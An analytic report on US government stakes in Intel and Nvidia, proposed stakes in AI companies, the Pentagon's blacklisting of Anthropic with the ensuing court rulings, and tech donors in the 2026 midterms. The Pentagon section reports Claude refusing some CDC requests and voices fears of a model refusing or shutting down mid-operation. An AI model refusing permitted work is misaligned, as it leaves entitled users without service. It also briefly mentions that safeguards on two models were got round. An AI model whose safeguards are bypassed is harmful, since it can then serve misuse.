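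The government paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million Intel shares, using money it had already awarded to the company: $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to revive American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion from another government programme. Intel's shareholders had expected the company to receive this money without giving up any ownership. The government also paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80, a discount worth about $1.9 billion.

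In return, Intel escaped many of the conditions on the grants and the risk that Trump would withhold the money. The government took no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority control of its factories.

The deal turned out well on paper for Intel's other shareholders, as the share price had risen to about $37 by the end of 2025. Trump later said the stake had made the government about $60 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. That gain would require a share price of about $159, nearly eight times what the government paid.

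The CHIPS Act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees but does not mention buying shares, so the deal's legal basis is open to question. Intel might have objected, but it had agreed to the deal, as Nvidia had to its own. In a regulatory filing, Intel warned investors of possible lawsuits and said that having the American government as a large shareholder could harm its foreign sales, which made up about three quarters of its revenue.

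### A share in the AI companies

After the Intel deal, politicians began to discuss public shareholdings in AI companies too. On 5 June 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had argued for partial public ownership only days before. Sanders had also welcomed the Intel deal, because he had wanted the CHIPS Act to require shares in exchange for grants.

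Trump was under pressure over AI from his own side. Steve Bannon's programme *War Room* had been attacking AI companies for destroying jobs and concentrating power, and polls showed that Trump's voters were increasingly uneasy about AI. The White House had repeatedly blocked Republican bills to restrain the industry. Taking shares would let Trump show these voters that he was gaining something from the companies without regulating them. This would be a very mild version of what Albertus and Menaldo found in Latin America, where rulers took an older elite's property to reassure their own supporters.

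Four weeks later, Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to American sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $50 billion. Every other shareholder, including employees, would give up a twentieth of their holding. An engineer with $1 million in shares would lose about $50,000 in a deal she had no part in making, unless the government's goodwill raised the company's value enough to make up for it.

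Altman was also proposing that his competitors give the government shares. If only OpenAI did so, the government would have a financial reason to favour OpenAI, and rivals would have to match the offer or worry about their licences and contracts. If all of them gave 5 percent, none would gain an advantage, but a company that refused would stand out.

Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a government stake in the company. Trump had dinner with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 September 2026, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier that year for refusing contract terms. In an interview with TIME the next day, Trump praised Amodei's intelligence and said his views on AI safety differed from the media's portrayal. Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies. When the interviewers asked why the government didn't take shares in them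 as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

In the same interview, he opposed AI regulation and threatened the companies with unacceptable penalties if their AI agents broke into government systems. Without a regulation to read and prepare for, a company can't know in advance what penalty a president will consider suitable. The AI industry's safety pledge of September 2026 doesn't help much, because it was voluntary and gave the companies no legal protection from government interference in return.

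### Fair return, protection money or expropriation

Sanders's case for state stakes is good where taxpayers have put money into a company. A private investor who gave Intel $8.9 billion would have wanted shares. The case is weaker for the AI companies, because the decades of publicly funded research that benefited them also benefited many other businesses. If the aim is to give the public a share of AI profits, Congress could tax all the AI companies without anyone having to negotiate with the president.

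The way Trump made the deals suggests the companies were buying protection. Trump said Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion. Nvidia paid for permission to make sales that the government had stopped four months earlier.

Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute argued that the government's stake in Intel would lead the company to base its decisions on politics, and that other companies might feel pressure to buy from it. Rand Paul, a libertarian-leaning Republican senator, called the stake a step towards socialism. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. There were sound commercial reasons for the deal, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had nothing to do with it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that depends on export licences is also trying to please the government.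 The administration has also taken stakes in several mining companies, including MP Materials, Lithium Americas and Trilogy Metals.

"Expropriation" is too strong a word for what had happened by late 2026. Hugo Junkers lost his whole company, whereas Intel's owners kept about nine tenths of theirs and made money. Most of the mining companies wanted the government's investment. Nvidia's case is less reassuring because its payment rose from 15 to 25 percent within four months, although the second deal covered a far better chip.

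The Intel and Nvidia deals look most like payments for protection, and as usual with such payments, the companies can't enforce the bargain. A small government stake in a company does little to restrain a president from harming it. Suppose the government owns 5 percent of an AI company worth $1 trillion, and a president's decision wipes out a fifth of its value. The company loses $200 billion in value, but the government loses only $10 billion, and none of that is the president's own money.

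### Whether the tech right was ever libertarian

The historian Quinn Slobodian would not be surprised that the industry's leaders have put up with all this. He argued in Project Syndicate in June 2024, weeks before Andreessen and Musk endorsed Trump, that Silicon Valley's libertarians oppose the state only until it becomes a big customer, and he calls such people "techno-contractors". The investor Balaji Srinivasan called in 2013 for Silicon Valley's "ultimate exit" from the United States, then deleted his Twitter history in early 2017 when Trump was considering him to run the Food and Drug Administration. Peter Thiel wrote in 2009 that libertarians should escape from politics. In 2016 he spoke at the Republican convention, and Palantir eventually got nearly half its revenue from governments.

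His examples show that these men changed their behaviour, but not always that they dropped their principles. A sincere libertarian might want to run the Food and Drug Administration in order to shrink it. Slobodian himself mentions another motive. In 2020, Thiel wrote that an influential book about escaping the state had failed to predict the rise of China and advances in AI, and someone worried about these might sincerely decide that he needs a strong American government. But if Slobodian is even partly right, the leaders got contracts when the state grew and were not betrayed, while the voters who had taken their speeches seriously lost out.

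Angela McArdle, who chaired the Libertarian Party during the 2024 campaign, thought the alliance was worth it. She invited Trump to the party's convention in May 2024, where many delegates booed him. He promised to free Ross Ulbricht, who was serving a life sentence for running Silk Road, an online drug market, and whose case had become a libertarian cause. On his second day in office, Trump pardoned Ulbricht and said he had done it partly in honour of the libertarian movement. The pardon was a real favour to the movement's followers rather than its leaders, and it can't be reversed, but it required almost no sacrifice from him. Trump had also promised to put a libertarian in the cabinet, which would have required him to share some power, but no member of the party got a seat.

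Mike Masnick, the editor of the technology blog Techdirt, thinks founders who support Trump are acting against their own interests. In *Fascism For First Time Founders*, he argues that new companies need open competition, foreign talent, publicly funded research and rules that don't change with a leader's mood. When companies win through political favour, founders spend their effort on pleasing the leader instead of improving the product. The visa fee, with its waivers for chosen companies, is close to what he describes. He also says that Trump threatened to deport Musk over a policy disagreement, and that Joe Biden never made such a threat against a technology executive.

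Masnick overstates his case when he says that every authoritarian regime has eventually turned on the businesspeople who first supported it. Most of the German industrialists kept their companies under Hitler, and several of Boris Yeltsin's bankers are still billionaires. China has produced DeepSeek and Unitree under a government that punishes founders who displease it, so strongman rule doesn't stop innovation altogether. Masnick is more convincing when he argues that small companies can't afford to lobby for an exemption every time the rules change.

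Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who used to blog as Mencius Moldbug, is one of the tech right's favourite writers, though his early work contains a criticism of its strongman politics. Thiel has invested in his company, and Vice President JD Vance has cited him. Yarvin wants a chief executive with nearly unlimited power to run the country like a corporation. He argues that Apple, which is effectively a monarchy, makes better laptops than a government department would.

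In the Astral Codex Ten post *Moldbug Sold Out*, Scott Alexander shows that Yarvin used to insist on elaborate safeguards. The ruler could not come to power through an election or a popular movement, because he would then have to lie to his supporters and pay them off. A board of directors, representing shareholders who profit when the country does well, had to be able to dismiss him at any time. To make this possible, every government weapon would need an electronic code to fire, and the directors would hold codes that overrode the ruler's. They might live abroad or stay anonymous so that he couldn't arrest them. The state would also be one of many small ones, so that people and money could easily leave a badly run one. Yarvin warned then that without such safeguards, right-wing populism would end in something like Nazism.

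Yarvin's proposal was close to science fiction, as Alexander admits, but it addressed the same problem as Roger Myerson's model. Yarvin's board is a strong court because it can remove the ruler as soon as he cheats, and his patchwork of small states lets everyone leave for another state, but Trump's backers have neither protection. Alexander counts 16 tests that Yarvin once set for a trustworthy regime and finds that the Trump administration passes none. That score means little, because any elected American government would fail nearly all of the tests, one of which is that the regime must not have begun as an ordinary political party.

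Alexander's more important reply to the comparison with Apple is that its chief executive can't simply keep the profits, because shareholders could sue and the government would enforce the judgment. Nobody stands above a president in the same way, so courts, Congress and elections have to restrain him instead. Giving a chief executive unlimited power inside a company works well enough only because his power outside it is limited. Technology founders who want the country to run like their companies overlook the legal limits that protect their own shares.

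## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Intel and Nvidia both accepted the government's terms, so neither tested how far the law would protect them. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company sued.

Anthropic supplied the government but had never backed Trump. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged people he knew to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024, and he went to the World Economic Forum in Davos instead of Trump's inauguration. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of scaring people about AI to get regulations that suited it. The dispute shows which legal powers Trump's administration can use against an AI company, including one that backed him. But because Anthropic hadn't backed him, the dispute can't show how he treats a backer who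 disappoints him.

### The two excluded uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military users do things it forbade ordinary customers to do, such as offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision. Neither side disputed these facts, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

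In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", even in the most sensitive operations, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also thought the word "lawful" gave Americans little protection from surveillance, because Congress had written the existing laws before AI changed what was possible. For example, the government can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. An AI model could study such records for millions of people,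 which human analysts could never do.

The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was mostly over who had the right to decide.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and the defence industry. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, the law that Steve Bannon had wanted Trump to use against SpaceX, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict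 each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump posted that every agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then posted that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies started to comply within hours. An internal message at the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible.

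Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning, Michael, who had written the memo calling it a hostile company, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### What the two laws allow

Hegseth used two laws. One is a military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed because it feared that foreign suppliers might tamper with military computer systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage such a system, build something harmful into it or otherwise undermine it. A company designated under this law cannot supply products or services for national security systems, such as weapons and intelligence networks, directly or as a subcontractor.

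The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which includes 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Its definition is broader, covering sabotage or manipulation by any person, not just an adversary. A designation under this law stops defence contractors from using Anthropic's models on their Pentagon contracts, as MeriTalk reported. The government normally has to warn a company and let it respond before designating it, but Hegseth said the matter was too urgent. A company can challenge a designation directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in Washington and one in San Francisco.

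Neither law supports what Hegseth posted. Suppose an aerospace company uses Claude to write both guidance software for a missile and advertisements for its civilian aircraft. The designations would make it stop using Claude for the missile but not for the advertisements. Under Hegseth's post, it would have to stop both or lose its military work. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority to order this.

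### How the courts ruled

On 26 March, 27 days after the posts, Lin suspended all the measures before her. She did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and it could still switch to another supplier by the usual methods.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government and on 8 April refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI purchases during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The United States had been at war with Iran since the end of February.

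In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that the company didn't fit the procurement law's definition of a risk, because that law is about covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. Hegseth had not explained why milder measures wouldn't work. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He dated the four-page assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

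Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump's order to the agencies exceeded his constitutional powers, but on other grounds she blocked the agencies from carrying out the order.

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably treat Anthropic as a risk after it refused to allow the two uses, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Trump appointed both judges in the majority and Biden appointed Lin, but Henderson is also a Republican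 appointee.

The courts applied different laws, so both rulings can stand for now, but they also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit held that the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The timing fits either explanation, since Amodei refused and criticised the terms in the same public statement. Lin also had evidence that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and a memo in which Michael said the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That memo is hard to reconcile with the claim that speech played no part in the decision.

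On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

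| Government measure | What it prohibited | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Federal agencies using any Anthropic product | Blocked by Lin |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Blocked by Lin |
| Designation under the procurement law | Anthropic supplying national security systems | Struck down by Lin |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Contractors using Anthropic's models on Pentagon contracts | In force |

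Trump had dinner with Amodei two days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, but the designation stayed in place. The administration can therefore still offer to lift it in any later negotiation with Anthropic, including one over a government stake.

### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's position is stronger than the two social media posts suggest. A military has to know that its tools will work. If a commander plans an operation around an AI model and it refuses an instruction halfway through, soldiers may die. Katsas described "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A milder case had already occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but an army in battle might not have time for that.

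The negotiations gave the Pentagon more reason to worry. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon the company had no objection to it. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, the government's lawyers added that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect as it would hardware; if so, it has to trust the people who build them.

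Another, democratic argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can ban a weapon, but nobody elected Amodei. If one supplier can forbid the use of its technology in autonomous weapons, another could forbid the use of its satellites to defend Taiwan. People who worried when Musk threatened to withdraw the Dragon spacecraft have reason to take this argument seriously, even if they agree with Anthropic about surveillance and dislike Musk.

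These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Lin agreed that it could, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. But these reasons do much less to justify a blacklisting. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed Claude on a military system, Anthropic can't see how anyone uses it, change it or turn it off. The Pentagon and its contractors also test each new version before using it. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim, and the government argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic had ever tried to do this.

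The best argument for a formal designation is that even if the Pentagon cancels its own contract with Anthropic, Claude may still be part of products that other companies sell to it. The Pentagon's lawyers said its ordinary purchasing powers wouldn't solve this. Lin replied that Michael's memo had never mentioned the problem, and that the ordinary rules already restrict the use of suspended companies as subcontractors. Still, a narrow ban on Claude in weapons systems would be fairly easy to defend if Hegseth had followed the required steps, though the order to boycott Anthropic's civilian business would not be.

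### What the blacklisting cost

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers told Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. By early October, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. It had also removed them from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and selecting targets.

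Anthropic's direct loss was small, because the Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $100 billion by July 2026. Even if Anthropic earned only a third of that, the agreement would have brought in about 0.3 percent of its revenue.

Losing private customers would have cost far more. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, many of them afraid of what might happen if they kept working with it. One partner that spent millions of dollars a year on Claude switched to a competitor's model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. The investment firm 1789 Capital, associated with Donald Trump Jr., dropped a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars.

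Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect again, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. The range is very wide, and a company seeking a court order has good reason to make its losses look large, but the government gave Lin no evidence against the estimate. In September, Anthropic said the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

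Investors don't seem to have been put off. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 in the largest public offering on record and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Withdrawing probably cost 1789 Capital more than it cost Anthropic.

Anthropic's rising valuation doesn't show that the blacklisting was harmless. The government had already cited it to argue that the company didn't need protection, and Lin answered that her own order had prevented most of the damage. That protection had lasted almost eight months by the time of the listing. Without the order, investors might have paid much less for a company whose customers had to choose between it and the Pentagon.

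The courts helped Anthropic far more than they helped Lajos Simicska in Hungary. Judge Lin acted within a month, while Hungarian judges ruled for Simicska's company too late to save its contracts. Anthropic could also afford to fight two lawsuits at once, and most of its customers had no connection with the military. A startup that sold only to the Pentagon might have gone bankrupt before the first hearing.

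Even so, a court can't easily reassure customers. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, though the law doesn't require it, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Lin noted that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could quietly stop hiring those who kept working with Anthropic. A cautious contractor might therefore obey Hegseth's original order even though Lin had blocked it.

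The government didn't stop dealing with Anthropic entirely. In April it began discussing how to use the company's new model, Mythos, which is good at finding security flaws in software. According to news reports, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using it. Lin thought this showed officials didn't really fear sabotage. It also suggests Anthropic, like SpaceX, was harder to replace for some jobs than for others.

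### How rivals responded

OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's and Hegseth's posts. It said the agreement included safeguards, but Amodei told his employees in a memo that these were "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about them was "just straight up lies". The memo soon leaked. Google's and xAI's models were also available to the military, so Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers.

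OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon made it much easier for Hegseth to carry out his threat. Degussa lost business in Nazi Germany in a similar way, when officials gave the work to more cooperative companies. But a competitor has no duty to turn down a contract because another company has lost it, and OpenAI may have thought the Pentagon's terms were reasonable. The AI companies might also have broken competition law if they had agreed among themselves to refuse those terms.

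Many people in the industry supported Anthropic, though mostly not in their companies' names. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief with the D.C. Circuit "in their personal capacities", and four trade associations that represent large technology companies filed another. The docket lists no brief from OpenAI, Google or xAI itself. A company can help a competitor through its trade association without offending the president, but the president can then assume that the company doesn't care very much.

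The trade associations, concerned for their own members, said in a brief that Lin quoted that contractors had lost contracts and were having to rebuild products containing Anthropic's technology. After the September ruling, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the court had made it less clear what could get any contractor designated a risk.

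Anthropic also had supporters on the right. The libertarian Cato Institute joined a brief supporting the company, as did Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House. Cato had also opposed Trump's visa fee and his administration's stake in Intel. The only outside brief supporting the government came from a fellow of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

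Some of the tech right were less consistent. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, and the company shut off access to both. Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government that someone had found a way round the models' safeguards. Masnick noted on Techdirt that investors who had accused Biden of wanting to shut down powerful AI models were now cheering Trump for doing it. More than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter asking the administration to release one of the models (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*).

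Amodei wrote in his memo that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. If he was right, an alliance with Trump might have protected the company. But OpenAI also accepted terms that Anthropic had refused, so OpenAI's better treatment doesn't show whether loyalty or the contract mattered more. Answering that would require a case in which a company that supported Trump refused the same terms. The nearest case is Musk, who threatened to withdraw a spacecraft and kept his contracts, but the Pentagon and NASA had nobody else who could do the work.

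## The 2026 midterm elections and the backlash against tech money

Technology donors gave more than $600 million to Republican campaign groups before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. Joe Miller and Stephen Morris (2026) reported the figure in the Financial Times and wrote that the alliance with tech billionaires had badly hurt Donald Trump's party.

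The midterms test two of the dangers that a leader's rich backers face. His voters may reject them even if he stays loyal to them, or he may lose power, which would hurt them too. The midterms are a better test of the first danger, because Trump stays in office until January 2029 and still controls contracts, export licences and the veto. Hungarian voters, by contrast, removed Viktor Orbán himself.

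Even so, the Republicans lost heavily. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thought the Democrats might finish with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 House seats. According to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), the Democrats won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. They also won the governorship and a Senate seat in Texas.

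### Trump's voters and the data centres

Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI, use a lot of electricity, and many nearby residents blame them for rising bills. Many Americans also fear that AI will take their jobs. Trump's supporters share these worries, and Amy Kremer has tried to organise these supporters. She was a leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and she helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

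Kremer now chairs Humans First, which campaigns against the AI companies. She said of the industry's leaders, "All they care about is power and control and money," according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026). In June 2026 she was planning rallies against data centres in five states and working with progressive campaigners for AI safety.

Trump did little to calm these voters. He called warnings about AI a "hoax", said regulation would help China, and wrote in August that communities opposing data centres "want to be backwards and poor". ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) described how awkward this was for Republican candidates. Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted to slow AI development and stop new data centres there for a year. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was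 sponsoring a bill to make data centres pay for their own utilities. Rogers's opponent told voters that Rogers would do whatever Trump wanted, and both Rogers and Husted lost.

Kremer's campaign suggests that part of Trump's movement sees the technology billionaires as outsiders, so by Roger Myerson's reasoning Trump could have dropped them with little political loss. He defended them instead, and Republican candidates had to justify that choice.

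Polls confirm that people disliked the industry, but they are less clear about how Trump's voters felt. In a September Marquette poll, about two thirds of adults said AI was bad for society. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 13 percent said it was doing enough. Majorities that large must have included many Republicans.

*‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) reports a Navigator Research poll of closely contested areas in which 65 percent of voters agreed that AI executives belong to a corrupt elite. But the statement read to voters also accused the executives of selling addictive products and manipulating politics, which probably made it easier to agree with. A more useful finding is that 62 percent of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of big technology companies, so two months before the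 election, the Democrats had not yet won these voters over on the issue.

### Where the money went

Elon Musk promised in May 2025 to do "a lot less" political spending. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Said He’d Stop Political Spending*, his pause lasted two months, and earlier in 2026 he was the campaign's third-largest donor, behind Andreessen Horowitz and George Soros, before he overtook them both.

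Estimates of Elon Musk's total spending vary, mainly because journalists added it up at different times and from different filings. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) counts $445.6 million up to 14 October. *'I've done enough'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the New York Times had counted $474 million by the day before the vote. Bloomberg put the total at $486 million after the final filings in December, according to Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). 14ymedio's *Elon Musk donó más de 500 millones de dólares en las elecciones* (2026) puts it above $500 million. By any of these counts, he spent far more than in 2024.

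Musk spent the most on the Texas Senate race between Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general, and the Democrat James Talarico. Miller and Morris say he spent more than $200 million on Republican candidates for senator and governor there, and federal filings confirm most of that. Birenbaum and Serrano (2026), in *Elon Musk gave $158 million to Senate GOP group helping Paxton*, found that he gave $75 million on 9 September to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main outside group supporting Senate Republicans. The next day, the fund gave $75 million to a new group called Texas PAC. Two weeks later he gave the fund another $83 million, and a day after that it sent the same amount to Texas PAC.

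That brings the traceable total to $158 million. Birenbaum and Serrano estimated that Musk had put nearly $190 million into the race by mid-October, and Mesa's estimate is above $200 million. Musk's group, America PAC, also ran a large Republican turnout operation in Texas, which may account for much of the difference between the traceable total and these estimates. Very little went to the governor, Greg Abbott. *Elon Musk Sent Funds to Greg Abbot Before Receiving BILLIONS* (Erfan, 2026), from a fiercely anti-Trump newsletter, cites the Houston Chronicle in reporting that Musk gave Abbott's campaign $500,000 in May. Within about three months, Abbott had approved $1.66 billion in tax breaks for Musk's planned chip factory. The timing looks bad, but most governors would have wanted the factory even without a donation.

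Musk therefore contributed most of the $600 million from "technology donors," roughly three quarters to four fifths of it, depending on the estimate of his spending.

The AI industry's own campaign groups spent much less. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses federal spending records to compare groups that oppose strict AI regulation, chiefly the Leading the Future network, with groups that want stricter rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The groups that want stricter rules outspent the industry's groups, but much of their money also came from the industry, including $40 million that Anthropic gave to the nonprofit Public First Action. Some other groups on this side, which Gage calls "AI populists", attacked candidates they considered too close to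 the industry.

| Source of the money | Amount | What it supported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technology donors | More than $600 million, according to the Financial Times | Republican campaign groups | Republicans lost both houses |
| Musk, across the country | $486 million, according to Bloomberg | Mostly Republican groups | Same |
| Musk, in the Texas Senate race | $158 million traceable in filings, with estimates above $200 million | Paxton | Lost |
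| Donors linked to data centres | $9 million | Abbott, for governor of Texas | Lost |
| Leading the Future and its allies | $27.9 million | Candidates of both parties who favour light regulation | Lost its three most competitive races, won mainly safe seats |
| Groups that want stricter AI rules | $44.4 million | Candidates of both parties who favour regulation, and attacks on opponents | Most of their Democrats won and most of their Republicans lost |

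The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The figure for Abbott comes from *Greg Abbott raked in $9 million from data center donors*, by Mahajan and Goldenstein (2026), who note that he was calling for regulation of data centres while he took the money. About $5 million of the $9 million came from people who develop, own or run data centres.

Donors often try to rescue candidates who are already in trouble, so a loss doesn't prove that the money was useless. The Senate Leadership Fund had supported Paxton's rival in the primary and predicted that holding the seat with Paxton would cost $150 million to $200 million. Paxton boasted of suing social media companies, which made him an odd choice for a technology billionaire. Musk seems to have been paying for a Republican majority rather than for a senator who would do what his companies wanted.

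Musk could easily afford to lose the money. The $486 million was less than 0.05 percent of his $1 trillion fortune, equivalent to about $100 for someone with $200,000. His shareholders had more reason to worry. Miller and Morris reported that SpaceX and Tesla together lost $420 billion in market value within days of the election, more than 800 times what he had donated. Share prices move for many reasons, and a few days is too short a period to judge the election's effect, but the new governor of Texas threatens his plans there.

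### Did AI decide the election?

The local votes on data centres are the clearest evidence of a backlash, because people were voting only on data centres. According to Gage, voters opposed them in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states. Almost 20 of these measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. But such measures usually reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the share of all American towns that would reject a data centre may be lower than 98 percent.

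AI's effect on the races for Congress is much harder to determine. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Ball (2026), in *The great American techlash*, concludes from this that voters rejected big technology companies almost as firmly as they rejected Trump's movement. But Ball also says that voters named the economy and the cost of living as their main concerns, followed by corruption and the future of democracy. Voters can call several issues major factors and still decide mainly on the cost of living, and calling AI a factor doesn't show which side they took on it.

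Tech industry representatives deny that voters rejected the industry. Adam Kovacevich runs Chamber of Progress, a trade group founded with backing from companies such as Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple. *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Let's not confuse an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate." Kovacevich noted that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed bans on data centres won more often than those who supported bans. That is a fair point, but the candidates who opposed bans may have been running in states that were easier for Democrats to win.

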